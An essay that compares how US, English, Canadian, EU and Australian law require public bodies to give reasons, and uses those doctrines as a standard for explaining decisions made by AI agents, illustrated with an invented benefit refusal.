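# The duty to give reasons in administrative law as a standard for explanations by AI agents

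## Judicial review, reasons and AI agents: the background

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. In many situations it imposes a duty to give reasons, which legally requires public bodies to state why they decided as they did. Over several decades, courts have developed criteria for an acceptable statement of reasons, with human officials in mind. Public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in making such decisions, and some AI systems can take a case from application to outcome without a person directing each step. The courts' criteria are therefore worth examining as a standard for what an AI system should have to explain.

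An administrative decision is a decision that a public body makes under its legal powers. Examples include a council refusing a taxi licence, an immigration official granting a visa, and a ministry setting a limit on a pollutant. In the United States, Congress creates agencies to carry out particular statutes, and these agencies make most administrative decisions at the federal level. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes agencies making rules that bind the public, bringing enforcement actions, and deciding whether to grant a benefit or a licence. The main statute on the subject, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, defines "agency action" broadly, including a refusal of relief and a failure to act. Under the Act, courts review only final action, which means that the agency has finished deciding and that legal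 consequences follow.

### What judicial review examines

Someone who thinks a decision was wrong may have a right of appeal, and an appeal body can often make the decision afresh. In judicial review, a court examines only whether a public body's decision was lawful, not whether the court would have made the same decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a guide for the public in England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to the way a public body reached its decision. Even if the claimant wins, the body may be able to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully.

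In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court says that an English court asks whether the procedure went wrong, whether the public body stayed within its legal powers, and whether the outcome fell within the range of reasonable responses. In some cases it also asks whether the decision was proportionate. United States courts apply a similar standard, arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which they set aside agency action that the agency has not reasonably explained or that the record does not support. In the leading case, *State Farm*, the US Supreme Court held that a court is "not to substitute its judgment for that of the agency", but that the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice. A Columbia Law School commentary quotes a shorter version of the test, whether the final decision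 was "reasonable and reasonably explained", from *Seven County*, a 2025 environmental case.

This restraint does not extend to the meaning of statutes. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, as the Congressional Research Service explains, federal courts interpret statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. They mostly leave the agency to find the facts, weigh them and choose a policy.

A reviewing court therefore cannot test a decision by making it again. It needs something else to examine, most obviously the decision-maker's own explanation. Suppose a licensing officer turns an applicant down and writes only "refused". The officer may have relied on the applicant's criminal record, on a rule that the legislature repealed last year, or on personal dislike. The court needs to know which it was because it cannot rehear the application, and it may not supply a good reason itself. US courts judge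 an agency's action only on the grounds the agency invoked. If the explanation is inadequate, the court usually invalidates the decision or orders a remand, which sends it back to the agency to explain or make again.

English procedure further increases the dependence. Sales notes that judicial review ordinarily involves no oral evidence and no order to disclose documents. The court relies instead on a duty of candour, which requires the public authority to explain the relevant facts fully.

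In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo traces the American system to the railways of the nineteenth century, when legislatures handed rate-setting to expert commissions because neither they nor the courts could set rates quickly or well enough. Judges' lack of expertise also made it hard for them to check the experts' decisions. Caputo recalls Justice John Paul Stevens admitting, during deliberations over a technical pollution case, that when he was that confused, he sided with the agency. Courts and legislatures came to rely on records, reasons and disclosure instead of checking the substance of decisions. Meeting these requirements takes agencies a lot of time and work. A recent change to one number in the federal air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and a 200-page preamble, and the agency had to process 700,000 public comments.

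Reasons also matter outside court. Citizens cannot watch officials decide in real time, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that giving reasons partly compensates for this. It also proposes asking AI systems for legally valid justifications, because this could help where direct human oversight is no longer practical.

Courts impose three requirements on the explanation itself. Under the adequacy requirement, the reasons must be specific and complete enough for the person affected and a reviewer to understand and test the decision. Under the timing requirement, they must be the reasons the decision-maker relied on when it decided, not a post hoc rationalization, which is a justification first offered afterwards, usually in litigation. Under the record requirement, the court checks the reasons against the administrative record, the material that was directly or indirectly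 before the decision-maker at the time.

How well an official explains a decision does not show whether the decision is correct. The EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision is lawful in substance. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes this distinction from the case law and applies it to the records that organisations keep of their decisions. Brandes also wrote four automatic checks that can catch certain gaps and inconsistencies in such records, but a false record can still pass all four. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the statement of reasons to find out whether those reasons are true.

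### Three things called an explanation

Lawyers and computer scientists often mean different things by "explaining" a decision. For example, a bank might use an AI model to score loan applications and reject one.

A causal account of the refusal describes which inputs the model received, what it computed from them, and which of them were decisive. A justification gives reasons for the refusal by setting out the facts of the application and the lending rule, and arguing from them to the outcome. A general description covers how the system works across all applications, including the data it uses and the weight it typically gives to income.

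Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, uses the example of a human judge to distinguish causal accounts from justifications. A written judgment contains facts, legal provisions and an argument, which the parties can use. Nobody expects it to report which neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered during the hearing. A full causal account of the decision might well include bias and intuition. Górski concludes that a person refused a loan needs a justification, and that providing technical detail satisfies transparency rules only formally.

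That seems right but incomplete, because a justification is easy to write if it need not have played any part in the decision. A bank could refuse on one ground and write up another. Administrative law therefore requires a justification that the decision-maker actually relied on. Much of the difficulty with AI comes from this causal condition.

A general description of a model may not explain an individual decision. Górski points out that a model may give income half the weight across all applications even though credit history settled a particular case. An applicant who receives only the general weights learns little about her own refusal. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both accepted general weights as sufficient under data protection law, whereas an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, wanted reasons for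 the individual result too. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on AI in the public sector, reports that explanations of single decisions help a person challenge an official, while explanations of the whole system help groups challenge its deployment.

### What an AI agent can produce

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through several steps and takes actions, such as refusing a claim, with little or no human direction at each step. Most current agents run on a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and produces text. Given a benefit claim, an agent might read the form, query a database, look up a rule, write a letter and close the file. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with older AI models, which take one input and return one prediction. An agent's mistake at an early step can affect every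 later one, so an explanation has to cover the whole run.

Such a run can produce several kinds of explanation, three of which the model writes itself. The first is chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) obtained it by telling models to think step by step, cite evidence from the passage supplied, and then answer. The resulting rationales averaged between 31 and 36 words. The second is a rationale written together with the answer, much as a refusal letter contains a paragraph of reasons. The third is a new text that the model writes when a person later asks why it gave an output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, sorts explanations in much the same way, by whether the explanation comes before the prediction, after it, or together with it.

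The order matters to a lawyer who cares about timing, but it does not settle whether the text is true. Chaduvula and colleagues describe reasoning traces as self-reported and warn that they can diverge from what drove the behaviour. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which an AI system's explanation reports the factors that produced its output, and measuring it takes experiments.

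A log, by contrast, comes from software around the model, which can record each action as it happens, each call to an outside tool, what the tool returned, and the time. Raw logs are long and hard to read, so *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns them into a step-by-step report and then a plain-language summary. The method first splits the agent's task into separate requirements. It then checks each step against the log and marks a mismatch in the report if the agent acted as though it had confirmed a fact that nothing in the log supports. The method does not assess whether the final answer was correct, and a log of actions alone cannot show why the model preferred one action to another.

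The remaining kind of explanation is a set of scores showing which inputs mattered. In Górski's example, a score attributes 40 per cent of a loan refusal to the applicant's age, which is 55. A counterfactual is a closely related kind of explanation that gives the change that would have reversed the result. In this example, the applicant would have got the loan at 50 or younger. SHAP and LIME are two widely used scoring methods. LIME fits a simpler model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained.

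Attribution scores suit single predictions better than they suit agents. When Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to an ordinary classification task, the rankings of inputs were stable, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On agent tasks, including one in airline customer service, the scores could show which broad habits went with failure but did not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a given run. Checking each log against a fixed list of behaviours did identify this. It also showed that agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. The checker was a language model, which is some reason for caution. But a person whose claim has been refused wants to know about one run, and on this evidence the log explains a single run better than the scores do.

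### AI in government, and an example

Governments already use AI on a large scale, but mostly not as agents that decide claims. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Common uses include summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the total excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and most of the listed uses are still pilots or not yet in operation.

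The high-impact figure probably understates how often AI affects decisions about people. A use counts only if the AI is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this test is extremely narrow. A system that advises an official may not count, even if the official nearly always agrees with it. Sales mentions two British examples, an algorithm that helped the Department for Work and Pensions choose which benefit claims to investigate and a Home Office tool that gave visa applications a risk rating. Agents have begun to appear too. The US Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to sort public comments on proposed rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report.

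We can test the three requirements on an invented case that is simpler than any of these. People with more than 10,000 in savings do not qualify for a certain benefit. A woman claims it. Her bank account shows 11,400, but she says that 2,000 of it belongs to her sister. An AI agent refuses the claim.

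## When a decision-maker must give reasons

The woman in the example can probably insist on knowing why the agent refused her claim. Many other people affected by what public bodies do cannot, because no legal system requires officials to explain everything they do.

Decision-makers do not have to explain every decision, partly because explanations take time. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They say people expect an explanation when three conditions are met: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, it would be useful to know about a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect one. Administrative law often drops the last condition. A refused applicant usually cannot tell whether the official made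 a mistake until she has seen the reasons, so it would make little sense to demand evidence of one first.

### Five legal systems

The US Administrative Procedure Act imposes several separate duties to give reasons instead of one general duty. When a federal agency makes a rule after inviting public comment, section 553(c) requires a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The 200-page preamble to the fine-particle standard is a modern example. Section 557(c) applies to formal proceedings, in which another statute requires the agency to hold a hearing and base its decision on the evidence from it. In these proceedings, the agency must state its findings, conclusions and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion.

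Most people encounter neither procedure. They submit a written application and an official denies it. Section 555(e) requires the agency to notify the applicant promptly and briefly state the grounds for the denial. It need not state the grounds if it is only affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory.

Section 555(e) does not help a neighbour who objects to a permit that the agency granted. Judicial review partly fills the gap. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Transportation did not have to write formal findings before funding a highway through a Memphis park. But it sent the case back because affidavits written for the lawsuit were not an adequate basis for reviewing his decision. So an agency can lose in court for failing to explain a decision even when no statute required it to.

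The US Constitution also requires reasons in some benefit cases. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not cut off welfare payments without first holding a hearing, and that the decision-maker should then state the reasons and the evidence. Those claimants were already receiving payments, and the Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant, like the woman in the example, has the same protection.

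In England, public bodies have no general common-law duty to give reasons, so a claimant must rely on a statute or an exception. The leading case on the exceptions is *Doody* (1993). The Home Secretary decided how long prisoners serving mandatory life sentences would stay in prison as punishment, and did not tell them why. The House of Lords, then the highest court, required him to give reasons when he departed from the period the judges had recommended. It held that fairness required this for someone facing years in prison, and that the prisoner needed the reasons to find out whether the Home Secretary had made an error that a court could correct.

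Courts have applied the exceptions unevenly in later cases. In the *Institute of Dental Surgery* case, decided the same year, a court did not require a university funding body to explain a low research rating, because the rating was a matter of academic judgment. The court accepted that reasons might be required where a decision looked aberrant on its face, but the institute's rating did not look odd enough. In 2017, however, the Supreme Court ruled against Dover's council for failing to explain properly why it had allowed a large housing development in a protected landscape against its own officers' advice. Parliament has also created many specific duties to give reasons. British benefit regulations, for example, let a claimant ask for written reasons if the decision notice contains none.

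European Union law states the duty most broadly. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires all legal acts to state their reasons, including both general legislation and decisions about one company. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty in a right to good administration, but it applies to the EU's own institutions, not to national bodies such as a benefits office. EU law can still require national authorities to give reasons when they apply it. In *Heylens* (1987), French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma. The Court of Justice held that he had to be able to learn why, so that he could sensibly decide whether to sue.

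Canada's Supreme Court took an intermediate position in *Baker* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with four Canadian-born children, had asked to apply for permanent residence without leaving Canada. The Court held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, particularly when the decision matters greatly to the person or when a statute gives a right of appeal. It accepted an immigration officer's notes as the reasons and found that they gave a reasonable impression of bias. Without a duty to give reasons, the department could have withheld that evidence.

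Australia's High Court rejected a general common-law duty to give reasons in *Osmond* (1986), a case about a public servant who had lost a promotion appeal, so Australians rely on statutes instead. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, many people who could challenge a federal decision in court can first request a written statement of reasons. Where any federal Act requires written reasons, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires the decision-maker to also give the findings on material questions of fact and the evidence behind them.

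The five systems treat a refused benefit claim more similarly than their starting points suggest, because statutes cover so many common cases. They differ more over decisions like the research rating, where no statute applies and the loss is real but not severe.

### Why juries do not explain themselves

The seriousness of a decision does not by itself create a duty to give reasons. A criminal jury can convict someone of a crime that carries a life sentence without explaining its verdict. English law makes it an offence for jurors to reveal their deliberations, and US federal courts generally refuse to hear jurors' evidence about them.

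Twelve jurors may agree on a verdict for different reasons, so there may be no single set of reasons to report. Secrecy lets jurors speak freely and protects their power to acquit a defendant even when the evidence seems to show guilt. English judges have not been able to punish jurors for such acquittals since *Bushell's Case* in 1670. Other safeguards partly make up for the lack of reasons, since lawyers argue the case in public and the judge directs the jury on the law.

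The European Court of Human Rights considered these safeguards in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). It held that a jury need not give reasons if the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the trial. Belgium lost because the indictment and the questions put to the jury did not make clear why the jury had convicted Taxquet. The exemption offers little support for unexplained decisions by AI agents, because an agent that processes claims does not hear two sides argue in public and is not chosen at random for a single case.

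### Duties written for automated decisions

Data protection law gives rights to the person whose data a system uses, whether the system belongs to a ministry or a phone company. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises, and a benefits office would most likely rely on the last of these. Where such decisions take place, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case.

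The Court of Justice answered this question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

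The court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result in her case. The company had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, including why the real assessment differed from the one it had sent her. An explanation that gives only general weights would be hard to defend after this ruling. A complex formula or a description of every step would also be inadequate, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

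The company had also claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law excluded access as a rule where it would reveal a business secret, and the court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. This also gives the customer some protection against a false explanation, because the authority or court may see information that she cannot.

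These rights cover only solely automated decisions, so an organisation might try to avoid them by having an employee sign each one. The Court of Justice had already limited this tactic in *SCHUFA* (2023). The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The GDPR right does not apply, however, if an official really weighs the case.

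Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to some of those cases. According to *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission's consolidated text, a person can request an explanation of a decision that an organisation took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a human made the decision. The system must be of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, but Article 86 excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

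Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal normally falls under the GDPR. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet* should also govern Article 86. It says explanations should contain enough for people to spot breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight, and to complain about them. Both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve similar purposes, but Article 86 asks for the "main elements" of a decision. A court could read that as requiring less than *Dun & Bradstreet* does, which is an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

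It is also not entirely clear when Article 86 began to apply, but it appears to have been in force since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. That delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August.

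Article 86 may not be much use yet. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). An organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the legislature chose not to delay Article 86. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. Read literally, it exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly, and gives those meant for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits office that installed its agent in 2026 and did not significantly change the design might have no duty under Article 86 for nearly four years.

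Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has adopted its own safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. For significant decisions based on personal data and solely automated processing, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). "Information about the decision" is looser than "explanation", and British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* but do not have to follow it.

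Huq stresses that these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Britain has no equivalent of Article 86 to cover these cases. If an official genuinely considered a claimant's file with an AI recommendation on the screen, the claimant must rely on benefit regulations and the common law, including officials' duty to make reasonable inquiries.

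### Private companies that must explain

Private companies mostly do not have to explain their decisions to the people they turn away, but lenders in the United States do. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

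The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "income insufficient" can be enough if income really was a principal reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a notice when a lender, insurer or employer acts against someone because of a consumer report. The notice must include which agency supplied the report and how to dispute it. Neither law exempts human or automated decisions.

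The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on companies that host other people's content, such as social networks. Article 17 applies when a host restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments and suspending the account. If the host has the user's electronic contact details, it must send them a clear and specific statement of reasons by the date of the restriction, even if the user hasn't asked for one. Deceptive, high-volume commercial content is exempt.

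The statement must give the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, and how to challenge it. It must also disclose whether the host used automated means to detect the content or make the decision. The duty still applies when a human moderator is involved, although what the host discloses about automation will differ. Researchers can now study large numbers of these statements in a public database.

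### Three agents

Across these laws, the duty to give reasons often depends on how badly the decision affects an individual, how much discretion the decision-maker had, and whether the person can challenge the outcome. The effect of discretion is the hardest to predict. A bare refusal may be self-explanatory when a rule leaves no choice, which is why section 555(e) exempts such denials. Applicants learn very little from the outcome alone when an official has a wide choice. Yet the English dental institute was given no reasons because its rating was a matter of judgment.

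The agent refused the woman's benefit claim under a fixed savings limit, which seems to leave little discretion, but the result depends on whose money is counted. She says part of it is her sister's. If so, her own savings are only 9,400 and she qualifies. "Savings over the limit" does not tell her whether the agent rejected her account of the money or never considered it, so it does not explain the refusal. She has lost income and needs to know what to dispute. A US federal agency would owe her a brief statement of grounds. If no official had meaningfully taken part, she could use the GDPR in the EU or Article 22C in Britain.

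An agent that sorts the benefits office's incoming mail normally owes nobody an explanation, because moving a letter from one tray to another changes no one's rights. But if the agent filed the woman's appeal as junk and the office then rejected it as late, the agent would owe an explanation, since its sorting would have made her lose the appeal. The Digital Services Act already requires reasons for one kind of sorting, pushing a user's post down the feed.

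If an agent buys printer paper, its employer may want to know why it chose an expensive brand. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the comparable example of an investor who loses a client's money and may owe the client an explanation. The paper company that missed the sale is not owed one. For large public contracts, however, EU rules let an unsuccessful bidder ask why it lost and what advantages the winning bid had, and US federal law provides for debriefings after many competitive awards. A company could not rely on the GDPR for this, because it protects only natural persons. So a hospital's purchasing agent could order paper all year without explaining itself to any supplier, and then need reasons for every losing bidder when the hospital replaces its beds.

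## What makes reasons adequate

How specific and complete reasons must be to be adequate depends on the issues in the case. One sentence can be enough for a routine refusal, but an agency that explains a new rule at length can still lose in court because it left out one option. The tests are therefore easiest to follow through the cases that produced them.

### State Farm and the missing airbags

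In the 1970s too few Americans wore seatbelts, so the US Department of Transportation turned to "passive restraints", which work without the occupant doing anything. In 1977 the department required them in all new cars by the 1984 model year and let manufacturers choose between the two kinds, airbags and automatic belts attached to the door. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

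In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA rescinded the rule. The agency had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict much of an increase in belt use, and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

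The Supreme Court rejected this explanation, although it sounds respectable. Justice White (1983), writing for the Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, listed four grounds on which an agency's rule would normally fail. The rule would fail if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence it had, or gave one so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

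The benefits agent could fail in any of these ways. It might refuse the woman because she had complained about the office before, or never consider whether some of the money was her sister's. It might report savings of 11,400 when the bank statement showed 1,140. Or it might conclude that anyone who looks after money for a relative must be rich.

NHTSA's main failure was that it did not write a single sentence about an airbags-only rule. Its objection applied only to detachable belts, and it still accepted that airbags worked. If one of two permitted devices would not protect people, the obvious response was to require the other. All nine justices agreed that this omission was enough to invalidate the decision. The reasons the carmakers' lawyers later offered in court against such a rule came too late.

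White limited this point by saying that an agency need not consider every alternative anyone can imagine. Airbags were different because the existing rule already allowed them and the agency itself had found them effective.

The justices split five to four over the belts. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones, but NHTSA thought the cars and buyers in the surveys were not typical. White left that judgment to the agency but objected that it had ignored inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists already wore belts sometimes, and many of them might have left an automatic belt attached. White wrote that an agency can act when the evidence is uncertain but cannot justify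 its decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty".

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. He also thought that a new administration could reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits. The nine justices therefore split five to four on whether part of the same explanation was adequate, which suggests that adequacy would be hard to check automatically.

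The Court sent the matter back without deciding whether cars should have airbags, so NHTSA could have rescinded the rule again with a better explanation. In 1984 the Department of Transportation instead reinstated the requirement, with a provision that would cancel it if enough states required people to wear seat belts. A court may uphold a decision the judges think is wrong if the agency explained it well, and may strike down a sensible one if the agency didn't explain it.

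The American test somewhat blurs the line between judging an agency's reasons and judging its decision, because a judge has to look at the evidence to see whether the explanation contradicts it. But the judge does not look for the best answer. As White noted, a court will even uphold an unclear decision if "the agency's path may reasonably be discerned".

### The English, Canadian and European tests

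The leading English case is *South Bucks v Porter* (2004). Linda Porter, a Gypsy, lived in a mobile home on her own land in the green belt without planning permission. A planning inspector allowed her to stay because she was in poor health and had nowhere else to go. The council complained that the inspector had not properly explained how much weight her years of unlawful occupation carried. The House of Lords upheld the inspector's decision.

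Lord Brown's summary of the law is now standard. Reasons must explain why the decision-maker decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not mention every relevant consideration. They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, although judges should be slow to infer one. Reasons need not explain the whole dispute to a stranger, because the parties already know what they were arguing about. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused real prejudice.

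In *Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court put more weight on answering the parties' arguments. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to a couple who turned out to be Russian spies living under false names. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. She failed to deal with strong arguments that the exception covered only children whose parents had diplomatic immunity, which his did not. The Court held that her decision was unreasonable. Decision-makers need not answer every argument, but if they do not grapple with the central ones, a court may doubt that they were paying attention. The Court also held that reasons must reflect the stakes, so a decision with severe consequences for someone needs a fuller explanation.

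In *Sytraval* (1998) and many other cases, the EU's Court of Justice has required institutions to disclose their reasoning in a "clear and unequivocal" fashion, so that the people concerned can learn the reasons and the court can review them. The detail required depends on the measure and its context, including what the recipient already knows.

These tests would usually give the same result, but *Porter* and *Vavilov* start from what the parties disputed, whereas *State Farm* starts from the problem the agency had to solve. This could matter to a claimant who does not know what to argue. If the woman had never heard that money held for a relative might not count, she might not have mentioned her sister. A letter that left out the possibility that she held the money for her sister would look adequate under *Porter*, even if the bank statements showed regular transfers marked "for Anna". A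 judge applying *State Farm* could still ask why the agent had ignored those transfers.

### Changes of position

American courts expect more explanation from an agency when it abandons an earlier position. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to treat even a single broadcast swear word as indecent, after years of letting isolated ones pass. The Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency must also take account of people who seriously relied on the old policy.

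The rule came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let manufacturers sell e-cigarette liquids in dessert, candy and fruit flavours. The manufacturers said the agency's earlier guidance had led them to expect an easier test, for example by suggesting that they would not need long clinical studies. The justices accepted that manufacturers might have got this impression. But they found no firm commitment in the guidance about what evidence would be enough, so they unanimously held that the FDA had not changed its position on the evidence. An agency therefore has less to explain later if it keeps its guidance vague, which gives it an incentive to do so.

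A benefits office that uses an AI agent could change its position without anyone noticing. Suppose officials had always ignored money a claimant was holding for a relative, but the agent began to count it after the supplier updated the underlying model. The office could not show awareness of the change, because nobody there would know about it. The doctrine mainly concerns policies that an agency has adopted, so a court might not apply it to an unnoticed drift in individual refusals. An office that wanted to meet the standard anyway would have to run old cases through the updated agent and compare the results with the original decisions.

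### Short reasons for routine decisions

A benefits office is not expected to explain its decisions in as much detail as a national regulator, and a brief explanation can be adequate. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal official had refused to charter a new bank in South Carolina, giving little more explanation than that the area already had enough banking services to make another bank uneconomic. The Supreme Court called the explanation curt but accepted it because it gave the reason that determined the decision.

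A federal appeals court took a different view of a similarly short letter in *Tourus Records* (2001). The Drug Enforcement Administration had told a company that its claim to be too poor to post a bond was "not adequately supported". The court said that this stated a conclusion without explaining it, but upheld the decision because internal memos from the time supplied the reasons. The company could not tell from its letter what was missing, whereas the bank's founders had learned enough from theirs to dispute whether their area needed another bank.

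Canada's Federal Court also allows visa officers to give brief reasons because they handle so many applications. It did so in *Patel* (2020), but set aside a refusal that did not respond to the applicant's evidence.

The e-cigarette case involved refusals on an even larger scale. In its first wave of orders, the FDA turned down 320 applicants who wanted to sell about 1.2 million products. It attached a long technical review to each refusal in the case, setting out its general findings about flavours and young people. Standard text is a sensible way to explain thousands of decisions that raise the same issue. But the FDA had told manufacturers that their marketing plans, meant to keep new smokers away, would be critical. It then decided not to evaluate the plans "for the sake of efficiency".

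At the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless because it had read other companies' very similar plans and refused them too. The justices sent that question back to the lower court. A large caseload may therefore justify short or shared reasons, but it is a poor excuse for not reading what the agency had asked applicants to send.

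The allowance for a high volume of decisions is also harder to justify for an AI agent. Courts tolerate short letters partly because officials have little time, but an agent can quickly write a separate page for each of 10,000 claimants. Long letters still take claimants time to read, however, and can make the one sentence a claimant needs hard to find.

### How strict courts are in practice

Gersen and Vermeule argue in *Thin rationality review* that *State Farm* did not make the Supreme Court take a "hard look" at agency reasoning, though law students learn it as the case that made judges do so. Agencies won 59 of the 64 arbitrariness challenges (92 per cent) that the Court decided on the merits from its 1982 term up to their study. They think *Baltimore Gas*, which the Court decided 18 days before *State Farm*, is far more typical.

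In *Baltimore Gas*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent storage site existed, so the assumption was a prediction. The Court upheld it and said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

Gersen and Vermeule also defend this leniency. Agencies have limited time, money and information, so they can have good reasons not to look for the best possible policy. Experts may also know things they cannot easily explain to a judge. On this "thin" view, an agency must act on reasons, but "we had to choose a number, and more research would have cost too much" can be one of them.

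The 92 per cent figure covers only one court, which selects its own cases and often takes one because a lower court has ruled against the government. It also leaves out decisions that agencies explained more carefully, or abandoned, because they expected a challenge. The two 1983 cases are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. The Court deferred to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had discussed the uncertainty openly and explained why it thought the assumption reasonable overall, but not to NHTSA, which had written nothing about airbags. An agent that never mentioned the sister's money would be in NHTSA's position.

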